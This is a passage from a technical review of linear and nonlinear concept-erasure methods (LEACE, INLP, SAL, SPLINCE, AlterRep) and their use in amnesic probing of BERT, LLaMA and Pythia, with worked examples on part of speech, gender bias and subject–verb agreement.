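The mean squared change is $\mathbb{E}(x_1 - 0.8x_2)^2 = 1 - 1.28 + 0.64 = 0.36$. Both edits remove all linear information about $Z$, because $x_2$ has zero covariance with $Z$. But $x_2$ predicts much of $x_1$, and LEACE keeps the part that $x_2$ predicts.

The difference also affects whether the edited activation looks natural. When $x_2 = 2$, the best linear prediction of $x_1$ is 1.6, with a typical error of 0.6. LEACE sets $x_1$ to 1.6, while the orthogonal projection sets it to 0, which is 2.7 typical errors from the prediction.

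In the earlier example, where $x = z\,v_1 + s\,v_2$, LEACE returns exactly $s\,v_2$. It measures number along the probe's direction $w$ and subtracts it along $v_1$. INLP needed two rounds and also deleted $s$.

LEACE edits an activation without using its label. For cases where the label is available, *LEACE* derives an even smaller edit, which shifts each class so that its mean equals the overall mean. In the example with correlated coordinates, this edit has a mean squared change of 0.16 if $Z$ is 0 or 1 equally often.

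The LEACE matrix minimises the average squared change in the activation whichever inner product is used to measure length, so the result does not depend on how one weights the coordinates. But even a small average change in the activation can have a large effect on the output if later layers are sensitive to it, and the formula does not take those layers into account.

### Part of speech in one layer and in every layer

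*LEACE* repeats the part-of-speech experiment on unmasked BERT, using 18 tags from a collection of English sentences. It erases the tag information from one layer at a time, then runs the remaining layers to get the prediction. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of tags. Even after INLP had removed 360, a linear classifier could still predict the tags better than guessing.

The two erasers also had their largest effects at different layers. LEACE changed word prediction only mildly until layer 8 and caused the largest drop at layer 11, while INLP had its largest effect at layer 6. Elazar and colleagues had found the largest drop at layer 11 with INLP, on different data and with 12 tags. INLP's results across layers therefore seem unstable, and a peak at layer 6 is weak evidence that BERT uses part of speech there.

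LEACE does little enough damage to allow erasure at every layer, which is meant to keep later layers from rebuilding the property. *LEACE* calls this procedure concept scrubbing. Fitting all the edits on the original model would not work, since an edit at one layer changes the activations that reach the next. The algorithm therefore goes through the layers in order:

1. Run the text up to the current layer with all earlier edits in place.
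2. Fit LEACE to the activations that arrive there.
3. Apply the edit, pass the result through the layer, and continue with the next one.

The experiment used seven models from the LLaMA and Pythia families, which predict the next token. An automatic tagger supplied the part-of-speech labels. The experiment used about 4.2 million tokens to fit the edits and about the same number to test them. The comparison method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), is an orthogonal projection that maps the columns of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to zero. Like the projection to $(0, x_2)$ above, it ignores correlations between coordinates. For a two-valued property, SAL is the same as mean projection.

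The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column is the loss from predicting each token by its overall frequency, with no context.

| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
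| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

LEACE raised the loss of LLaMA 7B by 1.04 bits and SAL raised it by 2.55, although both remove all linear information about part of speech from each layer's input. The extra 1.51 bits must come from something else that SAL destroys. *LEACE* likewise concludes that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated how much the models depend on part of speech.

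The same reasoning casts doubt on some of the LEACE figures. Three of the four Pythia models did worse after LEACE than a table of token frequencies. Removing part of speech should not remove information about which tokens are common, so LEACE probably damaged other information in these models or produced activations that their later layers could not process normally. For LLaMA, the losses stay well below the frequency baseline, which is stronger evidence that the model uses part of speech.

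Repeated LEACE edits can produce abnormal activations. Unlike an orthogonal projection, LEACE can make an activation longer, as when the example above turns $(0, 1)$ into $(0.8, 1)$. In early scrubbing experiments, the activations at certain layers of some models grew until the output was no longer a number. The remedy was to mix the LEACE matrix with the SAL projection whenever LEACE would increase the total variance, using just enough SAL to keep the variance at its original level. Any such mixture still satisfies $P\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$.

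### Three erasers compared

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues ran the amnesic probing procedure with INLP, mean projection and LEACE on the same BERT model. INLP used 779 projections for dependency labels, 765 for fine part of speech and 240 for coarse part of speech, while the other two methods removed 41, 45 and 12 directions. The accuracies below are percentages for predicting unmasked words from the last layer, where the unedited model scores 94.12. The number in brackets is the accuracy after removing an equal number of random directions.

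| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.74 (4.67) | 79.49 (93.98) | 86.82 (93.71) |
| Fine part of speech | 14.60 (4.86) | 65.39 (93.85) | 70.96 (94.01) |
| Coarse part of speech | 72.95 (90.21) | 86.87 (94.05) | 90.18 (93.95) |

The estimated effect of erasing dependency labels was about 85 points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. Removing random directions with INLP did more harm than removing the targeted ones, so the 85-point drop was not evidence that the model uses the labels. Random removal did almost nothing with the smaller edits, so the remaining drop is at least specific to the chosen directions.

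The order of the properties also changed. With INLP, removing dependency labels had the largest effect, as in the original experiment. With both newer methods, removing fine part of speech had by far the largest effect, 29 points with mean projection and 23 with LEACE. These methods remove 45 directions for fine part of speech and 41 for dependency labels, a difference too small to plausibly explain such a large gap in effect.

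But even the newer figures depend on the choice of eraser. Mean projection and LEACE delete the same linear information about the dependency label, yet the drop is 15 points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. An experimenter can report either drop as the effect of that eraser on BERT, but has no basis for calling it the amount BERT depends on dependency labels.

Both methods largely passed the test of whether the erasure worked. After LEACE, a linear probe recovered the dependency label 14.33% of the time, compared with 11.44% for always guessing the most common label. For fine part of speech, the figures were 16.28% and 13.22%, and for coarse part of speech, the probe was less accurate than guessing. The theorem limits loss rather than accuracy, so it is compatible with a probe doing slightly better than guessing. The small gaps may also reflect differences between the fitting and test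 data.

When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the correct labels back and retrained the output layer, accuracy after LEACE reached 96.58% for dependency labels, 96.83% for fine part of speech and 96.79% for coarse. Mean projection gave almost the same results (96.75%, 96.81% and 96.80%), while INLP reached only 87.06%, 92.23% and 96.56%. The extra training alone raises an intact model's accuracy to about 97% or 98%, so LEACE and mean projection seem to have destroyed little beyond what the labels and retraining could replace.

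The pattern is similar in the masked setting, where BERT's accuracy starts at 56.98%. LEACE lowered it to 48.20% for dependency labels, 37.60% for fine part of speech and 50.44% for coarse, while random removal lowered it by less than half a point each time. Erasing coarse part of speech reduced accuracy by 6.5 points, compared with 3.9 in the unmasked setting, even though accuracy started lower. This fits the idea that BERT relies more on the property when the input doesn't contain the word. The label control is less useful here, because restoring the labels raised accuracy above the unedited model's for every method, including INLP.

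The pattern of errors was also similar across erasers. All three methods reduced accuracy mainly on function words such as conjunctions, determiners and pronouns. Accuracy on determiners fell by 79 points with INLP and by 68 with either mean projection or LEACE. Accuracy on nouns fell by 16 points with INLP and 5 with mean projection, but rose slightly with LEACE. On verbs, it fell by about 10 points with INLP and not at all with the other two. These figures appear to be based on small counts, since one category's accuracy of 54.55% is what six correct words out of eleven would give.

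The random control still matches only the number of directions removed, not the size of the edit. In the masked setting, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report that the cosine similarity between the original and edited activations for dependency labels was 0.81 after mean projection and 0.97 after removing 41 random directions. For an orthogonal projection, the squared cosine is the share of the activation's squared length that remains. Mean projection therefore removed roughly a third of the squared length, and the random projection about 6%. Some of the 15-point drop could come simply from removing more of the activation.

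*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a fairer control, comparing LEACE with random erasures matched for energy, the size of the edit. It erases negation from BERT and measures the change in distance between the activations for pairs of minimally different inputs. LEACE reduced this distance by 3.2% at layer 3 and 9.9% at layer 11, while the matched random erasures changed it by at most 0.3%. Edit size alone cannot explain that result, but the experiment measured activations rather than the model's output. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' experiment would need the same control on word prediction.

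### What nonlinear layers can still read

Two classes can have equal means and still be easy to tell apart. If half the plural subjects lie at −1 along some direction and half at +1, while all the singular ones lie at 0, both means are zero and grammatical number is linearly guarded. A later layer with two ReLU units can still compute $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x) = |x|$, which is 1 for every plural and 0 for every singular.

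Real activations contain information of this kind. After R-LACE deleted one direction from GloVe vectors to remove gender, two types of nonlinear classifier still recovered it more than 90% of the time. After mean projection, a nonlinear classifier scored 81.6%, close to the 85.0% after INLP. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) recovered gender with over 99% accuracy after a linear erasure, using classifiers built on kernels, which are nonlinear measures of similarity. They then extended the R-LACE game to kernels. This hid gender from a classifier with the same kernel, but classifiers with other kernels could often recover it.

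A linear guarantee over the whole dataset can also fail within parts of it. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports that linear leakage can be small overall but large within individual classes of the main task. For example, if plural subjects shift activations to the right in questions and to the left in statements, the shifts can cancel in the overall means, but a reader that distinguishes questions from statements can still recover the subject's number.

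Concept scrubbing reduces the problem in the middle layers because each edit erases whatever the previous layer made linearly readable. However, the nonlinear parts of each layer still receive the hidden information. *LEACE* notes that even when only a linear classifier reads the edited activation, a second classifier can recover an erased property from the first classifier's probabilities.

Work since 2025 has come closer to removing nonlinear information, but usually with substantial damage to the rest of the representation. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) look for an orthogonal projection that makes the classes match in their whole distributions, not only their means. They tested it on BERT's representations of short biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. Their best compromise applied LEACE first and then kept 150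 of the 768 dimensions. A nonlinear probe's accuracy on gender fell from 99.4% to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% expected from guessing, but accuracy on profession also fell, from 80.0% to 65.5%. The edit removed 618 dimensions, more than INLP had needed to remove for fine part of speech in the original experiment.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, replaced projections with a series of small trained networks, each of which reduces the remaining nonlinear dependence on the unwanted attribute while preserving other information. On three datasets, the best earlier method left nonlinear probes 8 to 14 points above chance, and theirs brought the probes close to chance. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, preserved more of the other information. With gender accuracy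 on the biographies at about 56%, they kept profession accuracy at about 74%, compared with 56% to 61% for Akbari and colleagues' method.

Simai and colleagues train an encoder that turns an activation $x$ into a vector $z$, and a decoder that rebuilds $x$ from $z$ and the label. A penalty discourages dependence between $z$ and the label. They prove that if the decoder rebuilds $x$ perfectly and $z$ is independent of the label, $z$ keeps as much information about $x$ as any label-independent vector computed from $x$ can. Training on finite data does not guarantee either condition.

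Amnesic probing cannot use these encoders directly, because BERT's next layer was trained to process activations and $z$ is a different kind of vector. The decoder can turn $z$ back into an activation, but it needs a value for the label, so the result has a chosen value of the property rather than none. Simai and colleagues used this method to make a language model's text less toxic. Reconstruction errors accumulated when they replaced whole activations, so they added only the difference between two decoded versions to the original activation.

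Their proof also assumes that the label is independent of everything else in the activation, which is far from true of grammatical labels. *LEACE* conjectures that hiding a property from every nonlinear probe without destroying other information is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose. Whether or not the conjecture holds, an edit that hid part of speech from every probe in unmasked text would have to delete much of the word's identity, which BERT needs for its prediction.

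## A gender probe that damages a profession classifier

Many properties that researchers want to erase overlap with information the model needs, as part of speech overlaps with word identity. In a collection of biographies, for example, most nurses may be women and most surgeons men. A probe trained to detect gender can then rely partly on profession, and erasing what the probe detects also damages information about profession. Kumar, Tan and Sharma proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the activations contain a perfect signal for gender, so that a probe could detect gender without using profession.

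### Why the probe leans towards profession

The proof starts from three premises, given here for gender and profession:

1. The activation splits cleanly into a gender part and a profession part.
2. The gender part alone allows a linear classifier to predict gender perfectly.
3. Take the best probe that reads only the gender part, and the training examples closest to its decision boundary. For those few examples, some linear function of the profession part also predicts gender correctly.

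The first two premises make the probe's task as easy as possible. The third requires only a few examples. If the profession part has more dimensions than the number of these examples, some direction in it will usually separate them.

Under the three premises, a maximum-margin probe, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example, always gives the profession part some weight. INLP's support vector machines are designed to find this boundary, and logistic regression approaches it on separable data if training continues long enough.

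To see why, start with the probe that reads only gender and tilt it by a small angle $\theta$ towards profession. An example at the original margin $\gamma$ now lies at a distance

$$\gamma\cos\theta + b\sin\theta$$

from the boundary, where $b > 0$ measures how strongly its profession part points to the correct gender. For small $\theta$, the first term shrinks by about $\gamma\theta^2/2$ while the second grows by about $b\theta$, so the distance increases. Examples farther away can lose a little distance without becoming the nearest. The tilted probe therefore has a larger margin, even though its accuracy was already 100%.

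An example with six people shows how a gender probe can damage a profession classifier. Let the first coordinate of each activation encode profession, positive for nurses and negative for surgeons. Let the second encode gender, positive for women and negative for men. One female nurse has her activation at $(0.75, 1)$, and one male surgeon has his at $(-0.75, -1)$. The other four people, one for each combination of profession and gender, have activations at $(\pm 0.5, \pm 2)$.

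The probe $(0, 1)$ depends only on gender and has a margin of 1. The probe $(0.6, 0.8)$ also classifies everyone's gender correctly, with a margin of 1.25. No probe can have a larger margin, because the female nurse at $(0.75, 1)$ and the male surgeon at $(-0.75, -1)$ are only 2.5 apart. Training therefore selects $(0.6, 0.8)$.

### A classifier that ignored gender now depends on it

INLP deletes the probe's direction. For the female nurse at $(0.5, 2)$, the probe's score is $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 2 = 1.9$, so the projection gives

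$$(0.5,\ 2) - 1.9\,(0.6,\ 0.8) = (-0.64,\ 0.48).$$

Her profession coordinate has changed sign. A classifier that reads only that coordinate, and so ignores gender completely, now labels her a surgeon.

The new profession coordinate is $0.64x_1 - 0.48x_2$, which depends partly on the old gender coordinate, $x_2$. Among the four people at $(\pm 0.5, \pm 2)$, the classifier now labels both women as surgeons and both men as nurses. The two people nearest the boundary both move to $(0, 0)$, which is on the boundary, so the classifier can't label them. Its accuracy falls from six out of six to two out of six. An experimenter using amnesic probing would conclude from this drop that the classifier had been using gender.

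Later rounds cannot repair the damage, because a projection has no inverse. After the first round, all six activations lie on one line. Gender is still partly readable along it, so INLP removes that line too, leaving nothing. Kumar and colleagues also consider a probe that puts all its weight on profession, so that the first projection damages profession and leaves gender intact. They think this is very unlikely, because profession alone would have to predict gender perfectly.

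The controls in the original BERT experiment would not reliably catch this problem. A random direction in 768 dimensions has, on average, 1/768 of its squared length along the profession direction, while the probe $(0.6, 0.8)$ has 36%. Deleting random directions would therefore do little harm, and the damage from deleting the probe direction would look specific to gender. The other control gives the model back the correct gender label and retrains the output layer. After one round of INLP, that would restore all six professions in the example, so the edit would appear to have removed only gender.

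### Erasing concepts from classifiers that do not use them

Real networks may not satisfy the theorem's premises, so Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on text classifiers. They trained each classifier only on examples with a single value of the concept to be erased, much as Ravichander and colleagues had done with tense, so the concept could not help predict the label. They then froze the classifier and applied INLP to its activations. If INLP removed only the concept, accuracy should not change.

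They used three real datasets, with the language model RoBERTa fine-tuned on each, and one synthetic dataset in which the activation was a sum of GloVe word vectors. They also varied $\kappa$, the share of examples on which the concept label and the task label agree. The labels are uncorrelated at $\kappa = 0.5$ and always match at $\kappa = 1$.

| Dataset | Task | Erased concept | Task accuracy after INLP |
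|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words such as "never" | Chance, except at $\kappa = 0.5$ |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60% when $\kappa > 0.5$ |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the sentiment positive? | Author's race | Below 60% when $\kappa > 0.5$ |
| Synthetic text | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length | 50% (chance) at every $\kappa$ |

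On the synthetic data, accuracy collapsed faster when the correlation was higher. Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. At $\kappa = 0.8$, task accuracy first dropped in the seventh round. At that point, changing a sentence's length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP. INLP had made the classifier depend on length, just as the projection in the six-person example made the profession classifier depend on gender.

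Ravfogel and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they introduced INLP. They erased race from a sentiment classifier for tweets and varied the share of positive tweets written by speakers of African American English, while keeping equal numbers of each race and each sentiment in the dataset.

| Share of positive tweets | Sentiment accuracy before INLP | After INLP |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% |
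| 60% | 78% | 74% |
| 70% | 81% | 66% |
| 80% | 84% | 67% |

Erasing race should cause some of this loss, because the rise from 76% to 84% before the edit suggests that the classifier was using race where it helped predict sentiment. But accuracy in the last two rows fell well below 76%, the level reached when race carried no information about sentiment, so INLP had evidently removed information about sentiment as well.

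For the results in the first table, Kumar and colleagues kept the task classifier frozen, as in amnesic probing, so these results bear on what an existing model uses. Ravfogel and colleagues retrained the last layer after the edit in the sentiment experiments. One could reasonably object that the sentiment results are therefore about fairness, where an engineer erases an attribute and then retrains the classifier, and not about what an existing model uses.

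A more serious limitation is that these experiments used INLP, often for many rounds. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any method based on probing classifiers will fail in similar ways. One of INLP's failures is that every projection shrinks the activations. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) address this in *Shielded Representations* by training a nonlinear probe and moving each activation to the probe's decision boundary, which does not reduce the number of dimensions.

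On GloVe vectors, a support vector machine with a radial kernel then recovered gender 69.9% of the time, compared with 94.4% after INLP. (Ravfogel and colleagues had reported chance accuracy for such a classifier after INLP.) But this method still uses a trained probe to determine what to remove, so the probe may rely on correlated information.

### Smaller edits on the biographies

LEACE and mean projection calculate the edit from averages and covariances, so a few examples near a boundary cannot determine the edit's direction. In the six-person example, LEACE moves the female nurse from $(0.5, 2)$ to about $(0.18, -0.12)$. Her profession score shrinks but stays positive, and the classifier still gets all six professions right.

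The usual test on real text is Bias in Bios, the dataset of biographies from the nonlinear erasure experiments, which De-Arteaga and colleagues collected from the web in 2019. Ravfogel and colleagues used 393,423 of the biographies. A classifier predicts the profession from BERT's summary vector for the text. Its bias measure compares how often it recognises women and men who have the same profession $y$:

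$$\mathrm{gap}_y = P(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{woman}, y) - P(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{man}, y).$$

The overall true-positive-rate gap is the root mean square of these differences across the professions.

| Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |
| LEACE | 79.3% | 77.3% | 0.198 | 0.084 |
| LEACE, classifier refitted | 79.3% | 78.1% | 0.198 | 0.158 |

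INLP trained 300 gender classifiers here, while LEACE needs to delete only one direction for a two-valued property. LEACE lowered accuracy by 2 points, compared with nearly 6 for INLP, and reduced the gap by slightly more. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments with different starting classifiers.

Refitting the profession classifier on the edited vectors recovered 0.8 of the 2 points of lost accuracy. That part of the drop came from a mismatch between the old classifier and the edited vectors, which still contained the relevant information. Refitting also nearly doubled the gap, which *LEACE* describes as a tradeoff for the higher accuracy. The refitted classifier treated men and women in the same profession differently, even though no linear classifier could predict gender better than a constant guess on the data used to fit the edit.

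### Protecting the task label

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose an eraser that explicitly protects the information correlated with the task. Later work calls it SPLINCE. If $Z$ is the concept and $Y$ the task label, SPLINCE finds the smallest edit $P$ that satisfies

$$P\Sigma_{XZ} = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad P\Sigma_{XY} = \Sigma_{XY}.$$

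The first condition, which LEACE shares, makes the concept linearly guarded. The second keeps the covariance between the activation and the task label unchanged. Both can hold only if the directions that covary with the task differ from those that covary with the concept.

Whether this helps depends on whether and how the classifier is refitted after the edit. LEACE, SPLINCE and the orthogonal projection SAL all delete the same directions and differ only in the subspace they project onto. An invertible linear map connects their outputs, so a linear classifier refitted without regularisation makes the same predictions after any of them. Holstege and colleagues prove this and note that the choice matters if the classifier stays frozen or if refitting penalises large weights. Amnesic probing keeps the classifier frozen, so its results can change with the choice of eraser even when the deleted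 directions are the same.

In a test on frozen models, they edited the last layer of three Llama models and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" after prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession had a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber", and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". They wanted to remove the effect of the stereotype and keep the effect of factual gender.

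In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59 before any edit, 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLINCE. For the factual score, the multiplier was 15.71 before any edit, 5.90 after SAL, 12.14 after LEACE and 24.27 after SPLINCE, so SPLINCE made the model's output depend more on factual gender than before. SPLINCE also raised the factual multiplier in Llama 2 13B, from 20.2 to 33.24, but lowered it in Llama 3 8B, from 19.02 to 13.43.

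An increase may be welcome in a system meant to rely on facts, but it is a problem for an experiment that should leave everything except the stereotype unchanged. SPLINCE also requires the researcher to decide in advance what to protect. If the aim is to find out whether a task depends on a property, protecting the covariance with the task label could hide some of that dependence. Holstege and colleagues add that the method sometimes fails in middle layers, because it preserves the protected covariance even when this requires a larger edit.

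### Gender among the nurses

A property that is linearly guarded over a whole dataset can still be decodable within subsets of it. Ravfogel and colleagues anticipated this in 2020, giving the example of gender among nurses. So in their biography experiments, they trained each of INLP's gender classifiers on people from a single, randomly chosen profession.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this is unavoidable whenever the task and the erased property are correlated and the edit keeps a linear signal for the task. Suppose a linear profession score averages $m$ for surgeons and $m + d$ for nurses, regardless of gender. If a share $\pi_w$ of the women and $\pi_m$ of the men are nurses, the average score of the women exceeds that of the men by

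$$(\pi_w - \pi_m)\,d.$$

Linear guarding requires every linear score to have the same average for both genders. If $\pi_w \neq \pi_m$, this forces $d = 0$, and the score no longer distinguishes nurses from surgeons. A score that still distinguishes them must therefore vary with gender within at least one profession.

For instance, suppose 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, the rest are surgeons, and every nurse scores 1 and every surgeon 0. The average score is then 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. An edit can equalise the averages by subtracting 0.3 from every woman's score and adding 0.3 to every man's. Female nurses then score 0.7 and male nurses 1.3, so the score now reveals a nurse's gender, which it did not do before the edit.

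This is a problem for amnesic probing with any linear eraser, including LEACE and SPLINCE. The original score did not depend on gender within each profession, yet any edit that linearly guards gender must change that score. When two properties are correlated, completely erasing one with a linear edit conflicts with leaving the other intact. A change in the output may then come from the correlation in the data and not from the model using the erased property.

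He and colleagues measured the effect in image models, using 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the property to erase was whether the image showed a chest tube, a common treatment for it. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung. They used AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with a tube above a random image without one, where 0.5 is chance.

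After LEACE, a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the edit. But on new images with the same diagnosis, the best classifier scored 0.771, down from 0.870 before the edit. On 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, the corresponding score averaged between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the image model.

Much of this leakage is nonlinear, which LEACE is not meant to prevent. A linear classifier scored 0.606 on the X-rays, but some of that linear leakage could come from fitting LEACE on different images from the ones tested. When He and colleagues fitted and tested on the same images, the linear classifier still scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups. Their theorem explains only this smaller leakage.

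Like the earlier refinement of INLP, their remedy erases the property within each task class. They apply LEACE to the covariances between the activations and the tube label among patients with the same diagnosis. This lowered the two linear scores to 0.502 and 0.483. It also preserved more of the diagnosis information than ordinary LEACE did. A linear probe for a collapsed lung scored 0.907 on the original vectors, 0.731 after ordinary LEACE and 0.865 after the within-class version. Nonlinear leakage within the diagnosis groups stayed about the same, at 0.767.

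Erasing the property within each class leaves it predictable from the task label, so a probe on the edited activations should still score above chance. Kumar and colleagues likewise note that even after a perfect removal, the remaining task information would predict the concept with accuracy $\kappa$. Reaching $\kappa$ does not prove that the removal worked, but pushing the probe's accuracy below $\kappa$ means deleting task information.

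The within-class edit suits a task with two diagnoses or 28 professions better than it suits word prediction. In BERT's unmasked setting, each word in the vocabulary would be its own class. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so the edit would have almost nothing to erase within those classes.

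## Erasing grammatical number compared with swapping it

Subject–verb agreement is a simpler test than predicting missing words in general. A missing word can depend on many properties, so it is hard to say in advance what removing one should do. To continue "The boy that holds the keys" correctly, a model has to give a higher probability to "goes" than to "go", and in English that choice depends only on the number of the subject, "boy". BERT gets it right almost every time, so it must have some information about the subject's number. An experiment can test whether BERT takes that information from the directions that a probe finds.

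The experimenter can erase number or swap it, so that a singular subject counts as plural. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, cover both edits with one formula. Let $b_1, \dots, b_k$ be the directions from $k$ rounds of INLP, at right angles to each other and of length one. The edited activation is

$$\tilde{h} = h - \beta \sum_{j=1}^{k} (b_j \cdot h)\, b_j.$$

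Setting $\beta = 1$ gives INLP's erasure. Setting $\beta = 2$ flips the sign of every coordinate along the directions INLP removes, which moves the activation to its mirror image. Larger values move it beyond that point.

If singular and plural subjects are equally common, erasing the grammatical number a model uses to choose a verb should lower its accuracy to about 50%, while swapping the number should lower it to about 0%. General damage to the activation can also lower accuracy to 50%, which is why erasure experiments need so many controls. Accuracy near 0% is much harder to explain by general damage.

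### Erasing number at the subject and at the verb

Erasure does have a clear effect on this task. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) used INLP to erase number from BERT's activations for Wikipedia sentences, either at the subject or at the blank where the verb belongs. At the subject, this lowered accuracy by 22 to 32 points in layers 0 to 6 and had no effect from layer 9 on. At the blank, it made little difference in the early layers but lowered accuracy by 9, 29, 33 and 23 points in layers 9, 10, 11 and 12. Removing as many random directions from those four layers lowered accuracy by at most one point.

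These drops are about as large as they would be if BERT always chose the more common answer. In a later selection from the same collection of sentences, about 70% of the subjects were singular and BERT was right 98.6% of the time, so always choosing the singular verb would lower its accuracy by about 29 percentage points.

Lasri and colleagues also used a better control than random directions, applying the directions learned from nouns to the blank and those learned from verbs to the subject. Neither edit did much harm, although both sets came from the same procedure and each encodes number for the other kind of word. BERT therefore seems to encode number separately for nouns and verbs.

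Information about the subject's number also reaches the blank indirectly. Preventing the blank from attending to the subject lowered accuracy by about 10 points, while preventing every word from attending to the subject lowered it by up to 40. Much of the information must therefore pass through other words, so an edit at one position can miss it.

### How AlterRep swaps a property

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, introduced a swap called AlterRep. It uses the same classifiers as INLP. Let $w_1, \dots, w_m$ be their directions, scaled to length one. Because these are at right angles, any activation splits into a nullspace part $h_N$, which INLP would keep, and one part along each direction:

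$$h = h_N + \sum_{i=1}^{m} (w_i \cdot h)\, w_i.$$

AlterRep keeps $h_N$ and puts all the other parts on the side that the experimenter chooses:

$$h^{+} = h_N + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{m} |w_i \cdot h|\, w_i, \qquad h^{-} = h_N - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{m} |w_i \cdot h|\, w_i.$$

$h_N$ and the other directions contribute nothing to $w_i \cdot h^{-}$, so $w_i \cdot h^{-} = -\alpha\,|w_i \cdot h|$. Since the strength $\alpha$ is positive, every classifier assigns $h^{-}$ to the negative class, whatever it predicted for $h$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ would give INLP's erasure. At $\alpha = 1$, the component of $h$ along $w_i$ flips sign if it was positive and otherwise stays the same.

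AlterRep inherits the weaknesses of the directions it uses. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a plural subject with $s = 1$ is at $(1.6, 0.8)$, and the widest-margin probe has the direction $w = (0.8, -0.6)$. The subject's mirror image is at $(0.32, 1.76)$, but a singular subject with $s = 1$ is at $(-0.4, 0.8)$. The probe now classifies the subject as singular, but the second coordinate, which encodes only the unrelated quantity $s$, has more than doubled. Swapping along the wrong direction can cause collateral damage just as erasure can. The advantage of swapping is that the experimenter can predict which way the output should move.

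### Moving a verb into a relative clause

Ravfogel and colleagues tested AlterRep on a property that affects agreement indirectly. In "The skater the officers love is happy", the verb "is" agrees with "skater" because it lies outside the relative clause "the officers love". If BERT uses the boundary of the clause to choose the verb, an edit that places the blank inside the clause should make it agree with "officers". They made three predictions:

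1. If the two nouns differ in number, placing the verb inside the clause should raise the probability of error, and placing it outside should lower it.
2. If the nouns have the same number, or the sentence has no relative clause, neither edit should matter.
3. If BERT represents different kinds of relative clause in the same way, directions learned from one kind should also work on the others.

To learn the directions, they used five kinds of relative clause, with 4,800 sentences of each, and matched sentences without one. The same word appeared inside a clause in some sentences and outside it in others. All the verbs were in the past tense, to keep information about number agreement out of the directions. The edit changed eight directions with $\alpha = 4$. They tested it on 1,750 sentences per construction and measured the probability BERT assigned to the wrong verb when choosing between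 "is" and "are".

The first prediction held in part, and only in BERT's middle layers. The edit that placed the verb inside the clause raised the probability of error by up to 14 points, at layer 7. The edit that placed it outside lowered the probability by at most 2 points, at layer 6, and the error bars overlapped. The starting error was only 8%, which left little room for improvement. In sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong verb, this second edit lowered the error by up to 16 points. That drop is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because an edit that merely made BERT less certain would also lower the error on sentences chosen because BERT got them wrong.

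The second prediction held, since the sentences that should not be affected showed no significant change. Directions learned from other kinds of clause had a similar but smaller effect, as expected under the third prediction if the different kinds of clause partly share a representation. Applying AlterRep with ten random sets of directions caused very small changes that fitted none of the predictions.

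A probe could tell whether a word was inside a relative clause with over 90% accuracy in every layer after the word embeddings, but only the middle layers showed the predicted effect. With an edit strength of $\alpha = 8$, and to a lesser degree $\alpha = 6$, errors rose even in sentences where the clause boundary should make no difference. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that such strong edits may move the activations too far from the original ones.

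An effect of 14 points is modest for an edit meant to reverse the answer. BERT may also use cues other than the clause boundary to find the subject, or the eight directions may capture only part of how BERT encodes that boundary.

### Reversing the subject's number

Hao and Linzen found a much larger effect by swapping number itself. They edited eight directions with $\beta = 5$, which multiplies the coordinate along each direction by −4. Editing every position in layer 8 reduced BERT's accuracy at choosing the right verb from 91.7% to 15.4%. Erasure could not have produced this result, and random damage would be unlikely to.

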